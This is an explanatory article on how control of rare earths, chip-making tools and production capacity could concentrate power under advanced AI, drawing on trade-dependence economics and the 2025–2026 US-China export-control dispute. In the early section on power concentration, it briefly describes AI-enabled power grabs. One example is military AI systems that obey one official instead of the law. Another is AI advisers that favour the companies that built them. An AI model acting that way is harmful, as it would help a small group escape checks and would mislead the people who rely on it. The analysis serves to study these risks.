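# Power concentration through control of strategic materials and production capacity under advanced AI

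## What power concentration, strategic materials and production capacity mean here

Power concentration through control of strategic materials and production capacity is a topic in AI governance that draws on economics and international relations. AI models run on chips, chips need electricity and very pure metals, and robots need motors, magnets and batteries. A government or company that controls one of these inputs can ask for something in return for supplying it, and can ask for a lot if buyers have no other supplier. How advanced AI would change this power is an open question. Advanced AI means AI that can do most cognitive work and, through robots, most physical work at a competitive cost.

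If one country has the best AI and another has the refineries and factories that the first depends on, which can dictate terms? The United States and China have been in roughly this position since 2025. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group's study of the AI supply chain, US developers built every model that has moved the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it put export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and electronics. Some carmakers cut or temporarily stopped production, according to the International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

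The two governments then agreed to a truce, which they have since extended for short periods. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of a wider set of rare earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Later that month it extended its suspension of a separate ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. General licensing requirements and a prohibition on exports to US military users remain in place, according to an analyst in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

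So far, neither the US nor China has dictated terms to the other. The economist Alessandro Rebucci, quoted in The National's *A test of metal* (2026), says the US has long had leverage through advanced technology and global finance, and China now has it through rare earth processing. Semafor's *Trump has to play ball with China on rare earths* gives more weight to China's leverage, because opening mines, building processing plants and training engineers takes years, and the US has to keep buying from China in the meantime.

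The timescales support Semafor's reading. A country that loses access to the best American model can download a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run, and be some months behind. A rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to complete, according to an IEA estimate cited by Rhodium Group. But a lag of some months might matter far more once AI does most research and factory work. China's leverage also weakens with use. Rachel Ziemba, an analyst quoted in The National, points out that the more China restricts supply, the more it encourages others to build their own.

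Most countries control neither strategic materials nor production capacity. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

### Power concentration

Power concentration here means that a very small group makes the important decisions and others cannot check it, which goes far beyond a hard bargain over tariffs. The idea comes from *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which describes a future in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions. The world is nowhere near that today. No country earns more than a quarter of world income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6% of world GDP.

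Hadshar sets out three routes to it:

- **Power grabs.** Someone uses AI to seize an existing institution, for example through military AI systems that obey one official instead of the law.
- **Economic forces.** Some actor becomes so rich that it can easily influence institutions or bypass them.
- **Epistemic interference.** People lose the ability to understand what is going on and to coordinate in their own interest, perhaps because the AI advisers they rely on favour the companies that built them.

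Experts Hadshar's team consulted disagree about which route matters most. The routes also reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and control of an institution makes it easier to get rich.

Control of materials and factories belongs mainly to the economic route, which Hadshar says could take three forms. Governments might stop serving their citizens once AI companies, rather than workers, pay most of the taxes. A country or company might outgrow the rest of the world combined. Or the leader in AI might claim the resources of outer space first. Physical inputs matter most directly to the second, because an economy cannot expand faster than its supply of machines and metals allows. Hadshar attributes the wealth to a monopoly on AI itself. A monopoly on something AI requires might have the same effect, though that needs a separate argument.

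Hadshar calls all the economic routes quite speculative and gives reasons why power might stay spread out. AI might never become as capable as these routes require, or AI that improves AI might speed up progress only a little, so that no developer keeps a big lead. Regulation might redistribute the gains. People who hold power now, including voters and the press, will also try hard to keep it.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a July 2026 post by Stead and Hobbs, sets a stricter standard. It requires that AI enables an actor to acquire power, that the actor uses this power to disempower a majority of people, and that the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist.

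The two definitions differ on whether temporary control counts as power concentration. Suppose the executives of one company control the only supply of an essential machine and use that control to settle every major question of policy around the world for ten years, until a rival builds the machine and their hold ends. Power was extremely concentrated during those years under Hadshar's description, but not under Stead and Hobbs's, because the arrangement turned out to be reversible. Hadshar treats permanence as something that makes concentration worse, whereas Stead and Hobbs make it part of the definition. The difference matters a good deal for physical inputs, because monopolies over them often erode. Hadshar's looser definition makes it possible to discuss the dangerous years before anyone knows whether the hold will last.

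Stead and Hobbs are also more explicit about hardware. They list uneven access to chips and data centres among the ways an actor could acquire power, and suggest that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure may use it to dictate terms to others.

On either definition, a country is not a small group. If China or the United States gained power over everyone else, many people inside it might still have a say in how it used that power. Hadshar therefore adds the condition that the dominant actor must already be highly centralised, or a power grab must follow.

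### Materials, stocks and capacity

A strategic material is a raw or refined material that is hard to replace quickly and whose loss would stop important production. The IEA similarly ranks materials by how concentrated their supply is, how easily users can substitute something else and how much depends on them. Gallium, tungsten, graphite, cobalt, germanium and the rare earths used in magnets all rank near the top.

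Price is a poor guide to which materials are strategic, because a refusal to sell can do much more damage than a high price. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a vehicle's value, and if their price tripled, a car would cost about 0.1% more. Yet the IEA estimates that China's wider controls, fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the exposed output, not a forecast of losses.

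An actor can hold a flow of a material, a stock of it, or the capacity to produce it. In a household, tap water is a flow, measured in litres per day. Bottles in the cupboard are a stock, and it is useful to measure them by how long they would last. For a family that drinks six litres a day, 30 litres would last five days. A well with a pump is capacity, measured by how much water the family could draw each day, whether or not they draw it.

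Chinese makers of AI chips have faced all of these at once. Their chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that feeds data to the processor. US export controls ended legal shipments of HBM to China. Huawei and others have been using limited stockpiles, and once those run out they will depend on what Chinese factories can make. The main candidate, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), aimed to start mass production of one generation of HBM in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to deliver unproven.

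Production capacity and actual output can differ a lot. China has about half of the world's copper smelting capacity, according to the IEA, and runs it at around 85%, while smelters elsewhere run below 70%. China therefore produces at least 55% of the world's smelted copper. Smelters outside China could bring their idle capacity back into use in a crisis, provided they have not closed by then. Closures are a real worry because the benchmark fee that copper smelters earn for processing ore fell to zero in 2026.

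Foreign firms can also own a country's production capacity. Indonesia refines more nickel than any other country, but Chinese-owned firms control about 75% of its nickel refining capacity, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute.

Production capacity also includes know-how. One patented process improves the performance of rare earth magnets, and only one company outside China supplies the equipment for it, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese cost. A well-funded government could build a magnet factory and still need years to make good magnets.

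### The physical chain behind AI

Control over mining, the first stage of the chain, is uneven. China mines 59% of the world's rare earths but only 2–8% of its copper, cobalt and nickel, according to BOFIT.

Refining, which turns ore into usable metals and chemicals, is much more concentrated than mining. Excluding rare earths, the top refining country for each mineral had an average share of 72% in 2025, up from 70% in 2023, according to the IEA. China refines 94% of battery-grade graphite, 76% of cobalt and 74% of lithium. In rare earths, by contrast, the top supplier's share fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA projects 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Further down the supply chain, China makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. A new mine in Australia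 or Brazil therefore does little to reduce a carmaker's dependence on China if the ore still has to pass through Chinese plants.

US allies have the advantage in chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML has an estimated 94% of the market for lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. It is also the only company whose machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints especially fine circuits, according to cash.ch's *ASML mit Rekordumsatz und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 and expects demand for its systems to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

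Different companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Nvidia, a US company that designs chips but outsources their manufacture, had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC took 72.5% of all contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung, in second place, took 5.9%.

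The memory market is less concentrated. In DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, Samsung had 38% of revenue in the third quarter, SK hynix 29%, the US company Micron 21% and CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). In HBM, the two Korean firms, Samsung and SK hynix, have roughly 85% and Micron has the rest.

Data centres run the chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough power for 280 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, more than double the US figure. But Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so China's 280 gigawatts would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts would with Nvidia's system.

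Production capacity also includes robots and the factories that build them. Chinese companies make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. Replacing every Chinese part in Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited by Rhodium Group.

Some of these shares are of revenue and others are of tonnes or computing power, so they give only a rough picture. The chain loops back on itself, because rare earth magnets go into chip-making tools as well as robots. The country with the best AI does not own most of the plants behind it, and its position in chips depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies. By contrast, Rhodium Group judges that China is the only country with a credible path to self-sufficiency on its own.

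### From control of inputs to rule over others

The case for worrying about all this rests on four claims.

**Control of an input gives leverage**, the ability to win concessions because refusing would hurt the other side more than conceding. The truce over rare earths suggests that such control does give leverage, at least for a few years. China's falling share of rare earth refining suggests that buyers who feel threatened start to find other sources.

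**Advanced AI increases that leverage** by raising demand for chips, power and robots, and so for everything needed to produce them. But a capable AI might also invent substitutes or speed up the construction of new refineries, which would reduce the leverage of whoever controls the input.

If robots and automated factories can build more robots and factories, whoever has an early lead in industry might widen it without further outside help, until they no longer need anyone else's inputs.

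**Economic advantage can become rule over others.** This is the biggest step of the four. A supplier that can stop a car plant may well get a tariff lowered, but deciding another country's laws is harder because that country still has an army, courts and the power to seize whatever the supplier owns on its soil.

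## How dependence on an input becomes leverage

A supplier's leverage depends on how much each side would lose if the supplier refused to sell. If the only maker of a certain magnet stops selling to a carmaker, the magnet maker loses a small order, but the carmaker might have to shut a production line. The carmaker will therefore give up quite a lot to keep the magnets coming.

Market power, the ability to charge customers more than a good costs to make, is narrower than leverage. Leverage can also secure things that have no price, such as a lower tariff or a promise to stop buying from a rival. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this broader notion to model a dominant state that can demand mark-ups, import restrictions and political concessions.

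Leverage also differs from wealth, since a supplier with tiny sales can have leverage over a huge industry that cannot run without its product. Size does help in one respect, because the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a larger economy.

### Hirschman's account of dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how dependence becomes leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which discusses Nazi Germany's trade with Eastern Europe. He described two ways in which trade adds to a country's power. Through the supply effect, a country uses trade to build up stocks and shifts its purchases towards reliable partners (interest.co.nz). Through the influence effect, it gains a hold over its partners because they would suffer if it stopped trading with them. Hirschman thought this hold could arise from ordinary trade between a large country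 and a small one, even if neither had planned it. The sociologist Alondra Nelson applied the idea to the minerals used in AI in *RARE/EARTH* (2025).

In Hirschman's account, a country depends on a trading partner to the extent that it would struggle to find other suppliers and customers. Most later researchers measured the amount of trade, which is easier. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, instead simulated what would happen if trade stopped. Using a table of what 50 industries in each of 80 economies buy from one another, they cut almost all trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries in turn. Simulated firms turn to their remaining suppliers and customers but recover only part of the lost trade, and prices do not adjust.

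In the median pair of countries, one lost more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. The losses were close to equal in only one pair in seven. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. The trade balance was almost unrelated to which country lost less.

In the simulation, the United States had the advantage over all 79 of its partners, including China. The truce over rare earths need not contradict this result, because the simulation covers a complete break in trade and its 50 industries are too broad to isolate a single metal. A country that would lose a total trade war can still have leverage if it withholds one well-chosen input and keeps selling everything else.

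### A worked bargain

How much could the supplier of one input extract? Suppose an industry produces goods worth 1,000 a year and spends 2 of that on one input. Without the input, the industry would lose 400. The input's only supplier makes it for 1 and so normally earns a profit of 1.

The supplier now threatens to stop selling unless the industry pays more. What each side gets if they fail to agree is its outside option. For the industry, that means losing 400. For the supplier, it means selling nothing. At a price *p*, a deal leaves the industry 400 − *p* better off than no deal, and leaves the supplier *p* − 1 better off. If the two have equal bargaining power, they split the gains evenly:

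400 − *p* = *p* − 1, so *p* = (400 + 1)/2, or about 200.

An input that used to cost 0.2% of the industry's output now costs 20% of it.

Suppose the industry then develops a substitute that would prevent 90% of the loss. A cutoff would now cost it only 40, and the price falls to (40 + 1)/2, or about 20. The industry gets this lower price even if it never uses the substitute, as long as it could.

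Retaliation also lowers the price. Suppose there is no substitute, but the industry's government can do 300 of damage to the supplier, perhaps by withholding machines the supplier needs. If bargaining breaks down, the industry now loses 400 and the supplier loses 300. Leaving aside the supply cost of 1, the net transfer is (400 − 300)/2 = 50. If the industry had both the substitute and the means to retaliate, the transfer would be (40 − 300)/2 = −130, so the supplier would make concessions to the industry.

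Equal bargaining power is a simplification. In modern bargaining theory, the outcome depends on each side's impatience as well as its need, so a government facing an election in a month might settle for a worse deal than these figures indicate.

*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) set out a problem that this arithmetic also raises for Hirschman. Suppose the supplier already charges 200 and then demands that the buyer's government also change its vote at the United Nations. If the buyer values its current vote at 30, the supplier has to accept less money in exchange. The supplier will want that trade only if it values the changed vote more than the money it gives up, and how lopsided the dependence is has no bearing on whether it does. On this argument, asymmetric dependence alone does not produce political influence, and a large state that already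 sets its tariffs to extract as much as possible has no unused bargaining power to exchange for it.

In practice, few suppliers charge close to the most a buyer would pay. Companies that compete with one another may sell an input for 2 even though their government, acting for all of them, could get 200. The government can use the unclaimed 198 as bargaining room for political demands. The inputs to worry about are therefore those that are cheap to buy but would be very costly to lose, and rare earths are a good example.

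### Hubs and joint threats

Hirschman mostly considered pairs of countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at whole networks in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). For example, banks join the payment-messaging service that other banks already use, which makes it more useful to the next bank, and eventually almost all of them depend on one hub. A state with legal authority over the hub can then read the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect, even though nobody built the hub as a weapon. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponised interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

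This leverage depends on law as well as market size. The United States and its allies can order SWIFT, the main messaging service for international bank transfers, to hand over information and to exclude a country's banks. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence on American soil.

Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. A metal that passes through a handful of refineries is closer to the chokepoints they describe, but control over it is likely to be shorter-lived. A magnet buyer can switch to a new refinery on its own, whereas a bank gains nothing by leaving SWIFT unless its partners leave too. China's share of rare earth refining has already started to fall. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain,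 calls concentrated control of AI's inputs a durable form of economic power, which seems too strong for refined metals given that decline.

Clayton and colleagues add that a state can get more out of several relationships by tying them together. Their model starts from the fact that much trade relies on trust. For example, a factory might want to buy chips and software on credit from two firms in the same powerful country. It could gain 15 by not paying for the chips, and if only the chip firm then refused to deal with it, it would lose 10 in future profits. Because the factory would come out ahead by cheating, the chip firm won't sell on credit, and the factory misses a purchase worth 8 to it.

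The powerful state now arranges for both firms to cut off any customer that cheats either of them. Cheating would cost the factory 60 in future profits, far more than it could gain, so the chip firm is willing to sell. The factory is 8 better off, and the state can ask for something in return. It might tell the factory to stop buying from a rival country, and the factory will agree as long as this costs it less than 8.

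Clayton and colleagues call this kind of coordination a joint threat and prove that the dominant state never does worse by combining every threat it can. In an extension of the model, the state can also threaten to cut off firms that reject its demands, which is closer to the threat in the bargaining example.

Compliance is voluntary in this model, which helps explain why foreign companies obey orders that have no legal force where they operate. When the United States demanded that European banks stop financing trade between Iran and other countries, the banks had more to lose from exclusion by the United States than from giving up the Iranian business. Clayton and colleagues define a state's Micro-Power as the largest private cost it can impose on its targets in this way, and its Macro-Power as the value of the resulting actions to the state itself. The two can differ greatly. For example,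 a bank might give up only a minor line of business, while the United States places a high value on isolating Iran.

Pressure can also have effects beyond its direct targets. The United States pressed European countries to stop buying telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The equipment is more useful when others have adopted it too, so each European country that stopped buying it made it less attractive in countries that the United States could not pressure directly.

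In this framework, an input is strategic for making threats if many sectors use it, it adds a lot of value and its substitutes are poor. The model assumes that all parties know what a cutoff would cost, but real governments often have to guess. Their guess depends mainly on how well producers could manage without the input.

### Why a cheap input can cause a large loss

An industry can lose 400 without an input it spends only 2 on, because other inputs can't take its place. A steering wheel is a small part of a car's price, but extra seats can't replace a missing one. Economists say that such inputs are used in fixed proportions. Much of industry is close to this in the short run, because companies have already built their machines and recipes around particular materials.

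The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs they use when the relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, producers use the inputs in fixed proportions regardless of price.

Economists often use the following formula for the share of output that remains when one input becomes scarce and all other inputs stay the same:

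*Y* = [*s* × *q*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *s*)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *s* is the input's share of costs before the shortage, *q* is the fraction of the input that is still available, and σ is the elasticity. For an input that makes up 1% of costs, the formula gives these losses of output:

| Elasticity of substitution | 20% less of the input | 30% less | 50% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
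| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 18% |

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, stress the contrast in the 20% column. Raising the elasticity of substitution from zero to 0.05, which is still very low, reduces the loss from 20% to 2.7%. When an input is a small part of production, even this little substitution can prevent most of the loss.

But the protection weakens quickly as the shortage deepens. At an elasticity of 0.05, losing half of the input reduces output by more than a third. If the input disappears, the formula gives zero output for any elasticity below one. A country might cope easily with a moderate shortage of some metal and still face disaster if it lost the whole supply.

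The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi explained why the cost share is a poor guide to large shocks. The cost share works well for a tiny shortage, since losing 1% of an input that makes up 1% of costs lowers output by about 0.01%. But as a hard-to-replace input gets scarcer, its price rises so much that it takes up a growing share of total costs, and each further unit lost does more harm than the last. In the table's example with an elasticity of 0.05 and a 20% shortage, the input's share of costs would rise from 1% to about 41%.

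Baqaee and Farhi's model also traces how a shortage in one sector affects others. A shortage can spread if customers have no other source, or fade if they import the missing product or if workers and machines move to where they are most needed. The inputs a country buys most of are therefore not always those that put it at most risk. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) makes this point about measures of trade dependence in general.

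### Germany's loss of Russian gas

In early 2022 Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germans argued about what would happen if the gas stopped, whether by Germany's choice or Russia's.

In *What if?*, a forecast published on 7 March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues assumed that Germany could import a little more gas from elsewhere and burn coal instead of gas in power stations, leaving the rest of the economy with 30% less gas. Using the Baqaee–Farhi model, they estimated a loss of 0.2–0.3% of national spending, or €80–120 per person. Because nobody knew the true elasticities, they added a more pessimistic calculation with an elasticity of 0.1, below most published estimates, which gave a loss of 2.2% of GDP, or up to €1,000 per person. They put the overall range at 0.5–3%, assuming that the government and the central bank would prevent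 a wider slump in demand.

Industry expected something much worse. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6–12% of output. Much of the worry was about cascades, in which a halt in chemical production would stop every factory that uses chemicals. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

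Russia itself cut off the gas. It reduced flows through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40% of capacity in June 2022, then to about 20%, and stopped them completely on 31 August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later.

Germany's economy nonetheless grew by 1.9% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. According to Moll and colleagues, Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries, including American liquefied gas shipped through Dutch terminals, and cut its total gas use by about 20%. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. Output in energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. The losses did not cascade through supply chains, because companies further along the chain could find other suppliers or import the affected products.

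Moll and Schularick helped to write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. GDP also can't directly show the cost of the cutoff, since nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas. But the 12% forecast could only have been right if the economy had been on course to grow by around 12%, which is absurd. The economist Tarek Hassan, invited to comment on the paper, agreed that events had borne out the prediction. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) added that good policy was key, because such forecasts assume that high prices still give people a reason to save gas. A government that had hidden the shortage from its citizens might have done much worse.

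Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany would have had enough gas for the winter even without the extra months of Russian supplies that helped fill its storage. Storage was about 65% full at the end of the winter, and would still have been about 25% full if Russian supplies had stopped at the end of March 2022.

The German government had acted on the gloomier view and kept buying Russian gas, and many observers thought that fear of a cutoff also made it more cautious about supporting Ukraine. Russia therefore benefited from a threat that turned out to be much weaker than it looked. In the bargaining example, an industry that believes it would lose 400 will agree to pay 200, even if its true loss would be 40. Overestimated dependence gives a supplier leverage, but only until the supplier carries out the threat and everyone sees the result.

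Governments are likely to make this mistake again, because the companies that know most about an input are often the ones with the most to lose. BASF may have been right about its own situation, but it had much less reason to consider how its customers would manage without its products.

Moll and colleagues draw a lesson for a possible conflict with China over Taiwan, warning people not to underestimate how well market economies adapt. The general warning is reasonable, but the German case is weaker evidence about inputs with a single dominant source. Many countries export gas, and after Germany found other suppliers, it had to manage with about 20% less. A carmaker cut off from the country that makes nearly all of the world's permanent magnets could face a much deeper shortage, and the right-hand column of the table would then apply.

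### When leverage fails

Dependence gives a supplier leverage only under certain conditions, and there are cases in which each of them has failed.

- Buyers must have few other suppliers. Russia provided about a third of Germany's oil and a quarter of its coal, but Bachmann and colleagues judged that other exporters had enough capacity to replace both. Threatening to withhold them would have achieved little.

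- Replacement must take a long time. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear output, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity, fell almost to zero within about a year. Japan had spare capacity to import liquefied gas and used that instead. Electricity prices rose by 10–40%, depending on the region. A foreign state that had been selling Japan this electricity could have raised its bills by cutting it off, but could hardly have shut down its economy.

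- The threat must be credible, which means that the state must be able to carry it out. Much of the internet's traffic runs through American companies, and the US government can oblige them to hand over information. But as Farrell and Newman point out, it had no domestic institutions that would let it order them to cut another country out of the network.

- The cost to the threatener must be tolerable. Germany was a major customer for Russian gas and could have threatened to stop buying it in the spring of 2022. Its government thought that the damage at home would be catastrophic, so it gave up that option.

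- The target must believe that the pressure will stop if it gives in. Under the nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions anyway. A government that expects punishment whether or not it concedes has little reason to concede.

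## Export controls on rare earths and chips as a test of leverage

Since late 2024, China has restricted exports of rare earths and a few other metals, and the United States has restricted exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. Neither country could quickly replace what the other withheld. Both governments carried out some threats and withdrew others, which makes the dispute the most direct recent evidence of how much leverage a country gains by controlling an input.

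### Why refining and magnet-making matter more than mines

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but they occur mixed together and are hard to separate because their chemistry is so similar. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with a solvent that binds to some elements slightly more readily than to others. When the two liquids settle into layers, each layer holds a slightly different blend, so the refinery has to repeat the process. Reaching a purity of 95–99% takes 100 to 1,000 rounds, according to a flowchart from Econofact (2025).

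Separating rare earths takes many stages because each stage changes the mix only slightly. If a refinery starts with equal amounts of two elements and each stage raises the ratio of one to the other by 5%, it needs about 95 stages to reach 99% purity, a ratio of 99 to 1. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat, can need up to 40 times as many stages as light ones, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* (2026).

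A magnet maker then has to turn the purified oxide into metal, alloy it, grind it to powder, press it into shape and bake it. Outside China, equipment for these later steps can cost 5–12 times as much and often takes two to three times as long to arrive, because the few firms that make it mostly build it for other industries. Engineers outside China also lack data on how different ores behave in the solvent, and China has restricted exports of the technology since December 2023. Financing causes further delay because investors want to see long contracts before they pay for a plant, and customers want to test the plant's output before they sign them.

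According to the IEA, China produced 60% of the world's mined magnet rare earths in 2024, 91% of refined ones, and 94% of sintered magnets, the strongest kind. In 2005 it made only about half of those magnets, and Japan made nearly all the rest. China doesn't need to own the mines to refine the ore. Myanmar produced over 40% of the world's mined dysprosium and terbium in 2024, and for decades it has sent its ore to China for refining.

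The Chinese government can also act on this position more easily than most governments could, because it can restrict supply without having to police a whole industry. It has set mining quotas since 2006 and gradually concentrated them in a few state-owned groups. By February 2024, only two held any quota, and one of them held the entire quota for the clay deposits that yield most heavy rare earths.

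### Two years of controls and suspensions

The US-China dispute over metals grew out of the one over chips. In December 2024 the Biden administration widened its limits on selling chip technology to China, and China responded by banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals go into semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium but mines only 36% of its antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

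On 4 April 2025, shortly after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require a licence for every export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets that contain them. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, unlike the earlier ban.

On 9 October 2025 China went much further. It added five more elements to the list, including holmium, which many magnet makers had started to use in place of the metals restricted in April. China had closed off a substitute within six months. It also announced that from 1 December foreign companies would need its permission to sell goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the item's value, a threshold reported in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). That is $1 of rare earths in a $1,000 motor. Goods made with Chinese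 processing technology would also need a licence, even for a sale within the buyer's own country. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long applied similar rules to semiconductors.

Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on sales of critical software to China. At the end of October, he and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls and the ban on the three metals for a year, but kept the April licences. Global Rift stresses that these licences cover the elements that matter most for high-performance magnets, so the suspension did not remove China's control over those elements.

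Both governments kept applying pressure during the truce. On 8 June 2026 the United States added firms to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China put ten American entities on its export control list, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply chain. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the move as largely symbolic for magnet exports but a real risk of higher costs and delays for those companies' projects.

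In November 2026 the United States and China extended their truce into January 2027. According to The National, the United States extended 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods and continued to hold off on measures against Chinese shipping. On 25 November it announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. VOA reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

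### What the controls achieved

The April licence requirements did the most visible damage. Exports of the restricted metals and magnets fell sharply in April and May 2025, causing the stoppages at carmakers. China then granted licences, and volumes recovered over the following months. But according to the IEA, dysprosium, terbium and gallium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in 2026, and germanium almost three times as much.

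The export controls, not tariffs, caused the shortages and probably most of the price gap. An American tariff makes Chinese goods more expensive in the United States, but it doesn't stop a German carmaker from buying a Chinese magnet or make gallium cost five times as much in Rotterdam as in Shanghai.

Licensing also gave China a way to slow supply without openly refusing it. The White House said China agreed at Busan to issue general licences, which would let an approved buyer receive many shipments for up to three years. Two weeks later, NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks* (2025) reported that the two governments were still negotiating the terms and that several exporters had seen no change. By then, the United States had lowered tariffs and paused several national security measures. A year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still urging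 China to carry out its commitments "fully and immediately".

It is harder to tell what Washington gave up because of the controls. It halved a 20% tariff imposed over fentanyl and suspended a rule from late September 2025 that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on an American blacklist. The tariff cut might well have happened anyway, because tariffs also cost American importers money and China offered other things in return, such as buying American soybeans again. The suspension of the blacklist rule is better evidence of leverage, because China announced its October controls ten days after the United States issued the rule, and the two governments then suspended both measures for a year.

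A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times describes China's mineral dominance as a powerful source of leverage that helped make Washington back down. That seems right about the tariffs and the newest restrictions, but China did not get the United States to drop its older controls on advanced chips, which China had wanted to weaken since before the trade war. China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States had been in force for almost a year by the time of the truce, and there is little sign that it achieved much alone. American buyers could try to get around the ban by buying through other countries, whereas the April licensing rules applied to buyers in every country.

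The October controls are the hardest to judge because China suspended most of them before they took full effect. The IEA's figure of $6.5 trillion in exposed production assumes that China refuses all licences. Nobody has seen how companies would respond to that, but the German gas episode is a reason to expect them to lose less than the full amount.

The United States still depends on Chinese metals. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon is supposed to stop granting most waivers to a ban on Chinese minerals in weapons. But officials have privately told large contractors that waivers will still be available in urgent cases, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026). Suppliers had warned that they could not otherwise deliver missiles, ammunition and engines, some of them needed for the war with Iran.

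### Chips, the opposite chokepoint

American leverage over chips depends on two foreign companies, ASML and TSMC. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld permission to export ASML's EUV machines to China since 2019, so Chinese chipmakers have to print their finest circuits in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. TSMC relies on American tools and software to make chips for Nvidia and others, which gives the US government legal power to restrict TSMC's sales.

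In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip export controls. A chip factory anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to supply certain advanced chips unless the company that designed them has approved or authorised status. Designers can get authorised status only if they are based in a country on a list of friendly countries, and even Israel is not on the list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The aim is to stop a Chinese company from ordering chips from TSMC through a front company elsewhere.

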